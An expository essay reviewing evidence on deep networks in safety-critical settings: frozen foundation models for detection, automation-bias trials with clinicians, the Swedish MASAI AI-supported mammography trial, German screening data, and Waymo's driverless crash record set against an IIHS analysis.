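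Frozen networks have done well on some medical images. *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026) tested networks on identifying the stages of an eye operation from video. The two larger versions of DINOv3 beat I3D, an established video network, in all five rounds of testing, and the smallest was about level with it. V-JEPA 2, a foundation model trained on general video, did poorly, so broad training does not guarantee success on surgical video. Outside medicine, *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) used one of the simplest possible heads on a small DINOv3 network, without fine-tuning the network itself.

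Results for rare classes depend on what help the model gets. On LVIS, a collection with more than 1,000 classes, many of them rare, SAM 3 scored 48.5 without training on it, against 38.5 for the best earlier system. Drawing a box around one example raised a related score from 54.7 to 78.4, but the box was in the same image as the objects to be found, and the test used only images that contained them. Such boxes are very useful for labelling data, but they can't help a moving car because nobody is there to draw them.

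The results on shifted data are encouraging. SAM 3 scored 56.4 on COCO and 55.7 on COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of object in sketches, cartoons, bad weather and other unusual forms. Grounding DINO, an older detector, fell from 45.7 to 35.3. The two collections contain different images, so SAM 3's near-equal scores don't prove that the shift did no harm, but it was clearly more robust than Grounding DINO. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, SAM 3 scored 65.2 for labelling every pixel, against 44.2 for a strong earlier model.

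These models also need a lot of computing power. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds to process an image on an H200, a data-centre chip, and needs eight of them to track up to 64 objects at 30 frames a second. Meta's 2026 update, *SAM 3.1*, tracks many objects together using a memory shared between them. *AdaDINO* (2026) aims to cut the computing, memory and energy that such models need on small devices. In driving, *Revisiting Birds Eye View Perception Models with Frozen Foundation Models* (2025) added a single layer to a frozen copy of DINOv3's predecessor and used it to help build an overhead view of a car's surroundings.

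### What it costs to prove that a change is safe

Engineers can give a network a new task in a few seconds by typing "a person riding a scooter". But to show with 95% confidence that a car misses fewer than one scooter rider in 1,000, they still need to test it on about 3,000 riders without a miss, by the rule of three. If one image in 10,000 shows a scooter rider, they have to search some 30 million images to find that many. They can't rely on the new detector for the search, because any riders it missed would never enter the test.

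AI can reduce the work of labelling. Carion and colleagues fine-tuned language models to check proposed labels, which roughly doubled the speed of annotation compared with people working alone. In another experiment, they left food and drink out of SAM 3's training, then added them using labels that AI had both produced and checked. With enough data, the results caught up with those from labels that people had helped to check. Wrong labels are a much bigger problem in a safety test than in training, which can tolerate some of them. If the detector and the AI that checks the labels both overlook scooter riders in the dark, the test will not count those riders as missed.

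Engineers also have to show that the network still recognizes the old classes. After fine-tuning, they have to retest all of them, and D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary accuracy tests won't be enough. Freezing the network can avoid much of this retesting if each class has its own yes-or-no output. Adding an output for scooter riders then leaves the pedestrian output the same for every image, so the earlier evidence about pedestrians remains valid. This may be the best argument for frozen networks in safety-critical perception, and it holds even if they aren't more accurate. It fails if the classes share a softmax, as in the CLIP example, or if the company switches to a newer frozen network. Engineers must also check how the rest of the car responds to the new output.

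Foundation models make one part of the proof harder. The National Academies committee treats the operational domain as the conditions that the training data cover, but nobody can easily list which road conditions appear in more than a billion web images. Engineers may also struggle to rule out that those images include some from a public test. The committee says that the scale of these models and their data has made it virtually impossible to trace errors to their source. It concluded that foundation models have immense potential but fall short of safety standards.

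Changing a network and proving the change safe are therefore separate tasks, and mainly the first has become easier. For everyday objects, a phrase or ten examples can now replace a new labelled dataset, as defenders of deep networks predicted. Specialist images still need more work, which is closer to what the critics expected. Proving safety takes less work where AI speeds up labelling or frozen layers preserve old evidence, but the number of test cases needed for a given failure rate is the same as it was before CLIP. Makers of approved medical devices must also follow their regulators' rules on updates, however easy the change.

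## Randomised studies with doctors and patients

Tests on images measure a network's errors, but what happens to a patient depends on what a doctor does after seeing the network's output. Randomised studies can measure patient outcomes directly. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or patients get the network's help, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. If the group with the network's help does clearly better, the network is very probably the reason, even if nobody understands how it works.

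### Heat maps and biased predictions

If explanations protect patients, doctors who see them should be better at rejecting a network's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each case, they judged how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting obstruction of the airways.

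Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps of the X-rays as well. When the model was biased, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so an attentive clinician had a clue that something was wrong.

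Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this as follows:

| Model | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from biased predictions by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat or not at all. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

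*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop in a passage on the counterproductive effects of transparency. This is misleading, because the drop was larger without the heat maps. Although the trial is good evidence that these maps were a poor safeguard, it doesn't show that they did harm.

Another possible safeguard is abstention, in which a model declines to give a prediction and leaves the decision to a person. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same illness in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They randomly assigned 125 to see every prediction and 134 to see a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction.

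On the diagnoses where the model was likely to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. Withholding predictions undid part of this loss, but clinicians then more often failed to treat a condition that the patient had. They had all confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative, but some may still have taken its absence as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition.

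The experiment also gave abstention an unrealistic advantage. The researchers knew the diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. A network in a hospital would have to base its abstentions on something like its own confidence, which is least reliable for patients unlike those in its training data.

### Automation bias among radiologists

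Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions even when other evidence contradicts them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists reading mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. They believed the suggested categories came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

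| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps are very large, but they overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include any help the radiologists got from correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to practice. The interface also displayed a heat map, as pictures in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show. Since every radiologist had access to it, the experiment can't show whether it helped or hindered them.

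In a smaller study that used a commercial AI product, ten British readers viewed 60 mammograms without AI and again with it at least six weeks later, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught (their sensitivity) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently with AI. The readers had a median of 14 years in the job, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

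False alarms from the same product did not do the same damage. When it had wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram, the readers correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time with AI and 21% without. A radiologist can examine a marked spot and dismiss it, but has no mark to check when the AI misses a cancer. The study wasn't randomised, since everyone read without AI first, and ten readers are too few for precise estimates. Still, it suggests that an AI system's missed cancers are more dangerous than its false alarms, and explaining only the alarms would not help radiologists find the missed cancers.

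Experience may give better protection in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of healthy brain scans as unremarkable without false alarms from the AI, but only 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both cases.

### The argument for validation

Before any of these studies appeared, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that doctors can't use explanations to judge whether to trust a network's answer for a particular patient. Like Rudin, they objected that a heat map doesn't show how the network used the highlighted area. They added that doctors tend to assume the network detected whatever they would have looked for there themselves. The map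 can therefore make even a wrong answer more convincing.

They recommended thorough validation instead, as with drugs, including tests at other hospitals. They still thought explanations could be useful for developing and auditing a system.

Language models raise a similar worry about persuasion. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had answered correctly on their own resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. Citations also made them more willing to accept correct advice. Answers with citations may have differed from the others in other ways too, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

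Several studies have found that explanations help, which is the most direct reply to Ghassemi and colleagues. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one in which clinicians who were given explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but not experts.

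The most striking favourable result comes from a Milan study led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, then with AI and Grad-CAM heat maps. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw an altered recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it 36.1% of the time without heat maps and 17.8% with them.

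There are two reasons to doubt that heat maps would work so well in a clinic. The heat maps always came last, so the radiologists had already seen the images twice, though at least a month apart. The researchers also altered the recommendations, apparently without altering the network. If so, the maps still reflected the original answer and could have contradicted the false recommendation. But when a network makes its own mistake, its Grad-CAM map shows the evidence for that mistake. Jabbour and colleagues' trial is better evidence about heat maps because it used models that were really biased and assigned the heat maps at random.

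Heat maps can also add little when the AI is right. In one study that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates as having a low risk of bias, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and saliency heat maps. The gain from adding the heat maps was not statistically significant.

Another reply is that Ghassemi and colleagues' argument applies to explanations added afterwards, and mostly not to interpretable models. A doctor who can correct a concept model's estimate of joint narrowing doesn't have to guess what a bright patch on a heat map means. This distinction is fair, but trials are also needed to find out whether interpretable models make doctors safer, since the heat-map studies don't show this.

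A network that does well in validation on images from many hospitals can still mislead doctors about the patients it gets wrong, so hospitals need to test doctors and the network together.

### How the Swedish screening trial worked

The best evidence that an opaque network can improve care comes from a randomised trial in southwest Sweden, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram there, a practice called double reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to either double reading without AI or screening supported by Transpara, a commercial deep-learning system. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women didn't.

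Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to read the image without the marks first. They were also told to recall every woman in the top 1% for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

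Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported an early safety check on the first 80,000 women. The scores had sorted the women in the AI group very effectively:

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
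| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The researchers could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening was finding only three cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the other group. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, then reported results for everyone:

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
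| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened (confidence interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and there were only seven more false alarms.

### Why interval cancers matter more than detections

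Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and a woman whose screening finds one may have unnecessary treatment. Lång and colleagues note that an older kind of detection software appeared to increase detection of in situ cancers, which haven't invaded the surrounding tissue, but not of invasive ones. It also raised more false alarms.

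Counting detected cancers also can't show how many a single radiologist missed among the 30,464 women with low scores. Many of those would be found only when a woman noticed a lump. An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Interval cancers usually have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so a good screening programme should have few of them.

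The researchers therefore chose the rate of interval cancers as the trial's main outcome. They decided in advance to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed the test because the upper end of that interval was just below the limit of 1.20.

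Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The counts are correct, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11. If AI really cut interval cancers by 12%, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The evidence supports the more modest claim that AI-supported screening reduced the number of readings by nearly half without a large increase in interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer of the more aggressive interval cancers, 43 against 59, but the researchers reported this difference only descriptively.

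They did find a significant improvement in sensitivity, which they calculated from the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers:

$$\frac{338}{338+82} \approx 80.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{262}{262+93} \approx 73.8\%$$

Finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity. If double reading had found 50 more cancers that would never have caused symptoms, its sensitivity would have risen to 77.0% with no benefit to anyone. In MASAI, AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than double reading but had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have caused symptoms before the next screening.

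Hernström and colleagues found that the increase in detected cancers consisted mainly of small invasive cancers that hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The number of lowest-grade in situ cancers didn't rise. This looks more like early detection than overdiagnosis. If so, the women in the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers in later rounds of screening.

### Why automation bias didn't spoil the trial

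The MASAI radiologists were probably subject to automation bias too. Lång and colleagues designed the trial to take advantage of it. They expected high scores to make radiologists search harder for cancer, and low scores to make them less likely to recall healthy women. This influence helps on average if the scores are right often enough.

Jabbour and colleagues' first trial gives a rough idea of how often is enough. Suppose a share $q$ of a hospital's patients get predictions as misleading as those of the biased models, and the rest get standard ones. Without heat maps, the average change in the clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points, is

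$$(1-q)\times 2.9 - q \times 11.3$$

This is zero when $q$ is about 0.20. If fewer than one patient in five gets a misleading prediction, the clinicians do better with the model than without it. With heat maps, the break-even share is about 0.33. Both figures are imprecise and depend on treating every wrong diagnosis as equally harmful. But they show how people can often follow bad advice in an experiment with 30% wrong suggestions and still do better overall with a more accurate system.

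The MASAI radiologists also had a good way to check the system's output, because they could look at a marked spot and judge it themselves without knowing why the network had marked it. They used their own judgement, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group. A clinician in the vignette study who saw a high pneumonia score and a bright patch on an X-ray had a much harder judgement to make.

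An explanation may fail to protect a patient who gets a wrong prediction, even though the opaque system helps patients on average. MASAI shows that an opaque network can be part of good care. No group in the trial used an interpretable system of similar accuracy, so the trial doesn't show whether opacity has drawbacks. A radiologist read every mammogram, so it also doesn't show how the network would perform alone.

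### Other clinics, new software and deaths

MASAI took place in one screening programme, with mostly experienced radiologists and a low rate of recalls. The researchers didn't record race or ethnicity, so they couldn't compare results between ethnic groups. The gains might also be smaller, or of a different kind, in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* mentions other randomised trials in Norway, Australia and the UK, which should help to show how far the results apply elsewhere.

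The trial used only one model of mammography machine. Lång and colleagues expect the AI's performance to vary with how machines process images, though less than performance varies between radiologists. A clinic with different equipment could test Transpara fairly cheaply on old mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known.

Software changes faster than trials can finish. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and its main result appeared more than three years after the last woman joined. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to 44.5% of interval cancers, down from 45.0%. The update therefore seems to have helped mainly with cancers that radiologists already found.

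The MASAI researchers are storing the trial's mammograms so they can run new versions of the AI on them. This will show whether the scores get better or worse, but not how radiologists will respond to them. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could eventually lead radiologists to rely too much on AI. Radiologists who have seen thousands of low scores turn out to be correct may look less carefully than those in the trial did.

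Nobody yet knows whether AI-supported screening saves lives. Deaths from breast cancer can come many years after diagnosis, and the trial followed women for only about two years. Even with longer follow-up, 106,000 women may be too few to detect a modest change in deaths, as they were too few to confirm a 12% change in interval cancers.

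## Records of driverless cars and medical classifiers in service

Evidence about driverless cars comes from records of ordinary service instead of randomised trials. The largest public record is from Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, which runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles this way in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

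| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

For the first three rows, Waymo's summary gives only the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, but the crash counts follow from these. It reports 55 fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 94.8%, so human drivers would have had about 58 (55/0.948) and Waymo had three. A count of three could easily be low by chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the true reduction between 85% and 99%.

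### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human figures are based on police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's analysts include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They count crashed vehicles, not crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, while a collision involving a Waymo usually involves only one Waymo. Across the United States, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it should.

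They then adjust for location. If $w_a$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven in area $a$ and $r_a$ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

$$r = \sum_a w_a\, r_a$$

Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving downtown, the fair human rate to compare it with is five.

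The last adjustment is for crashes that are never reported to the police. A federal estimate puts these at 32% of injury crashes, so every 68 in police records are counted as 100. Waymo applies this correction only to the figure for all injuries. Without it, the expected number would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82% with the correction.

Waymo still can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour, and neither side's figures include much driving in snow. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. That makes it right for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces typical driving, but a careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, partly addresses this by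 comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury.

The count of serious crashes can miss some, because Waymo includes a crash only when a police report confirms a death or an incapacitating injury, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The Phoenix figures imply only one serious crash by June 2026, but there are reports of two in nearby cities. A motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo in Tempe in September 2025, according to Boing Boing (2025). In June 2026 an SUV ran into a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, and its driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to a federal report reprinted in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. At least one of these crashes is apparently not in the count. The police may have rated the SUV driver's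 injuries as less severe than incapacitating, or their report may not have arrived in time.

An earlier version of the same page suggests that late reports could affect the count. Waymo's figures for the end of 2025 imply 38 expected serious crashes and three observed. Over the next six months, the expected number rose by 20 while the observed number stayed at three. Either that half-year was unusually safe or some crashes have not yet been reported. Even so, about nine serious crashes would have to be missing from the count to bring the reduction down to 80%.

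### An outside check

Waymo's employees built this comparison, so a separate one is valuable even if it is cruder. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published one in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024.

Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes by lowering Waymo's figures rather than raising those for human drivers. Companies have to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about crashes involving automated cars, and until 2025 this included the slightest contact. Drivers don't call the police about a scratched bumper, so police records of human drivers' crashes don't match the companies' reports. The researchers read each company's crash descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would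 have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and how well known the company was.

This left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

These figures depend heavily on the authors' judgement. The authors were sure that only 25 of the 64 crashes were reportable, and marked the other 39 "maybe". Counting only the 25 would make Waymo's rate about 88% lower than the human one. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes on public roads, however trivial, would make it 83% higher. The federal data recorded police involvement in 68% of the crashes (from all companies) that the authors had called reportable, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest, which suggests their choices were at least sensible. Including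 every "maybe" was also cautious, because it raised Waymo's rate.

The results by city show where the two analyses agree:

| City | IIHS, all reportable crashes | IIHS, injury crashes | Waymo, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −81% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −76% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −77% | −65% |
| Austin | +3% | too few to say | −84% |

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. This is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate there could have been anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo's later figure for Austin is much more informative because it covers 21 million miles.

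The two analyses' estimates of human crash rates differ far more in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 in the IIHS analysis by Teoh and colleagues. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark is about 1.45 times the IIHS figure, almost exactly the difference that the correction for unreported crashes would produce. Most of the extra difference in San Francisco probably comes from location. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo weights the human rate towards the places where its cars drive, largely the crowded city itself.

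Waymo's choice is better in principle, though it relies on a model of how risk varies from street to street. The choice also makes less difference than it seems to. Replacing Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco with the IIHS rate for that city, corrected for unreported crashes, would lower the expected number of injury crashes in all five areas from 1,024 to about 625. Waymo's actual count of 183 would still be 71% lower than expected.

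Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries, because a car with a human driver always has someone in it who could be hurt. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample (31 of 64) had nobody inside, and 81% of the empty cars' crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% for occupied ones. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer, and the fall in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists supports it, since their injuries are counted whether or not the car is empty.

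### What the crash counts leave out

Crash types reveal a little more about perception than crash totals do. If the networks often overlooked people or vehicles, Waymos would drive into them. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of running into the back of another vehicle was 91% lower than the human rate, though this is based on two crashes. Its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower, and chance could explain that difference.

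Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 later crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo striking someone when it could plausibly have been to blame. In that crash, it hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. But Waymo wrote the crash descriptions, so they are not neutral accounts of who was at fault.

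The newsletter found that most of Waymo's likely mistakes involved stopping in a bad place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves this crash out because it covers only surface streets and only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. The second rule is reasonable because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. But if driverless cars stop in odd places more often than people do, the comparison leaves out some of the harm they cause.

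Driverless cars can also cause harm without crashing. After a fatal gas explosion in Dallas, a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo and drive it out of the way of emergency crews (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). A delay like that could cause a death that wouldn't be counted in a crash rate.

The president of IIHS said the present federal reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate unless the company volunteers its mileage. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, because companies filed updates and contractors filed duplicates. Many descriptions were vague, and companies had blacked out some entirely. The records don't distinguish a person steering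 a car remotely from a person giving it advice. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage every month by location, and to use the injury scale that the police use. NHTSA raised the damage threshold in 2025, which removes many trivial incidents but doesn't solve the other problems.

### Deaths

Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. Waymo had driven almost that far by June 2026, and at its recent pace of about 17 million miles a month it would have passed that distance in July. But its cars had been in two fatal crashes by then, and with two deaths the same calculation requires about 578 million miles.

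One fatal crash happened in San Francisco in January 2025. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light with another car behind it when an SUV hit them at high speed, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. The pile-up involved six cars and killed one person. In another fatal crash, in Tempe, a Waymo had slowed to turn right and was letting a pedestrian cross, according to the federal report reprinted in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A motorcyclist ran into the Waymo's rear corner and fell into the next lane, where a car hit him and drove off.

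A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026, when an SUV hit a man crossing the road and threw him into an empty Waymo coming the other way. According to Waymo's account, reported by EVwire, the car had detected the man about 150 feet away and was already slowing in case he entered its lane. If that is right, the car's perception worked. Westword counted these three fatal collisions and reported that the Waymos were not considered at fault in any of them.

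Comparisons of Waymo with human drivers should count every fatal crash on both sides, regardless of fault, because the human rate includes drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or about six per 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were involved in two over that distance. If they were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would have had two or fewer about 6% of the time. The record on deaths is therefore promising but falls just short of the usual standard of evidence, and Waymo itself says it has too few miles to report a separate result for deaths.

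### What the record says about the networks

Waymo's record shows that a company can put a deep network in charge of a car's perception without making the roads more dangerous. But it doesn't show how much of that result is due to the network and how much to the lidar, radar, detailed maps and choice of roads. A person at Waymo can also help remotely when a car encounters something its software can't interpret, and the crash record doesn't include misclassifications that this person corrects.

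The record also combines miles driven with every version of the software. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so the average mostly reflects recent versions, but a fault introduced last month would barely change it.

Waymo's crash record gives some evidence on adaptability. In Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo has driven the fewest miles, it had 0.52 and 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.56 in Phoenix, where it started its public service. Whatever Waymo does to prepare its cars for a new city seems to work. The figures don't show how much new data, mapping or retraining this takes, which critics of deep networks would want to know.

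Tesla's robotaxis in Austin rely on cameras and have no lidar, so their record could help show how much lidar contributes, but there is too little public information to judge them. According to Understanding AI, Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. These counts mean almost nothing without the number of miles driven. Tesla also redacts nearly everything useful in its crash reports, including the description of what happened.

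Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive only about 920,000 miles there without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it does better. Tesla would also have to report how many of its miles had an employee in the car, since a person who can stop the car can prevent a crash that the network would have caused. Even then, a difference in their crash rates would be weak evidence about any one sensor, because Tesla and Waymo differ in so much besides lidar.

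Other fleets' safety records are also incomplete. The Chinese service Apollo Go says it has driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told the newsletter Understanding AI that censors remove posts about driverless cars crashing. In the United States, Zoox reported five injury crashes and May Mobility reported two during the months the newsletter studied. Some of these crashes happened with a safety driver on board, and neither company's record includes enough mileage for a fair comparison. A company with a poor record has an incentive not to publish its mileage, so it would be a mistake to treat Waymo as typical.

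### Medical classifiers in service

Some hospitals have studied networks in routine use, though medicine has no measure quite like crashes per million miles. One of the largest studies, PRAIM, followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). Two radiologists read every mammogram and could choose each time whether to use an AI system called Vara.

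The system labelled mammograms that looked clearly normal and raised an alarm if a radiologist was about to clear one it had rated highly suspicious. With AI, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, the two groups of women might have differed from the start. If the radiologists tended to use it for mammograms that looked easy, the AI group would contain fewer cancers and the system would look worse than it was. If they tended to use it for difficult cases, it would look better than it was. Eisemann and colleagues reweighted the data to account for which radiologists had read each mammogram and what the AI had predicted for it. This corrects for the most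 obvious problems, but it cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded. The Swedish MASAI trial addressed those differences too by using random assignment.

The system's alarms led to 204 cancer diagnoses among women whose mammograms a radiologist had first judged unsuspicious. This evidence depends less on the comparison between groups, although a second radiologist also read the images and might have found some of those cancers anyway. PRAIM had no results on interval cancers when it was published, so it is unclear how many of the extra cancers would ever have harmed anyone. PRAIM was larger than MASAI and took place under ordinary conditions, with 119 radiologists using the system as they saw fit.

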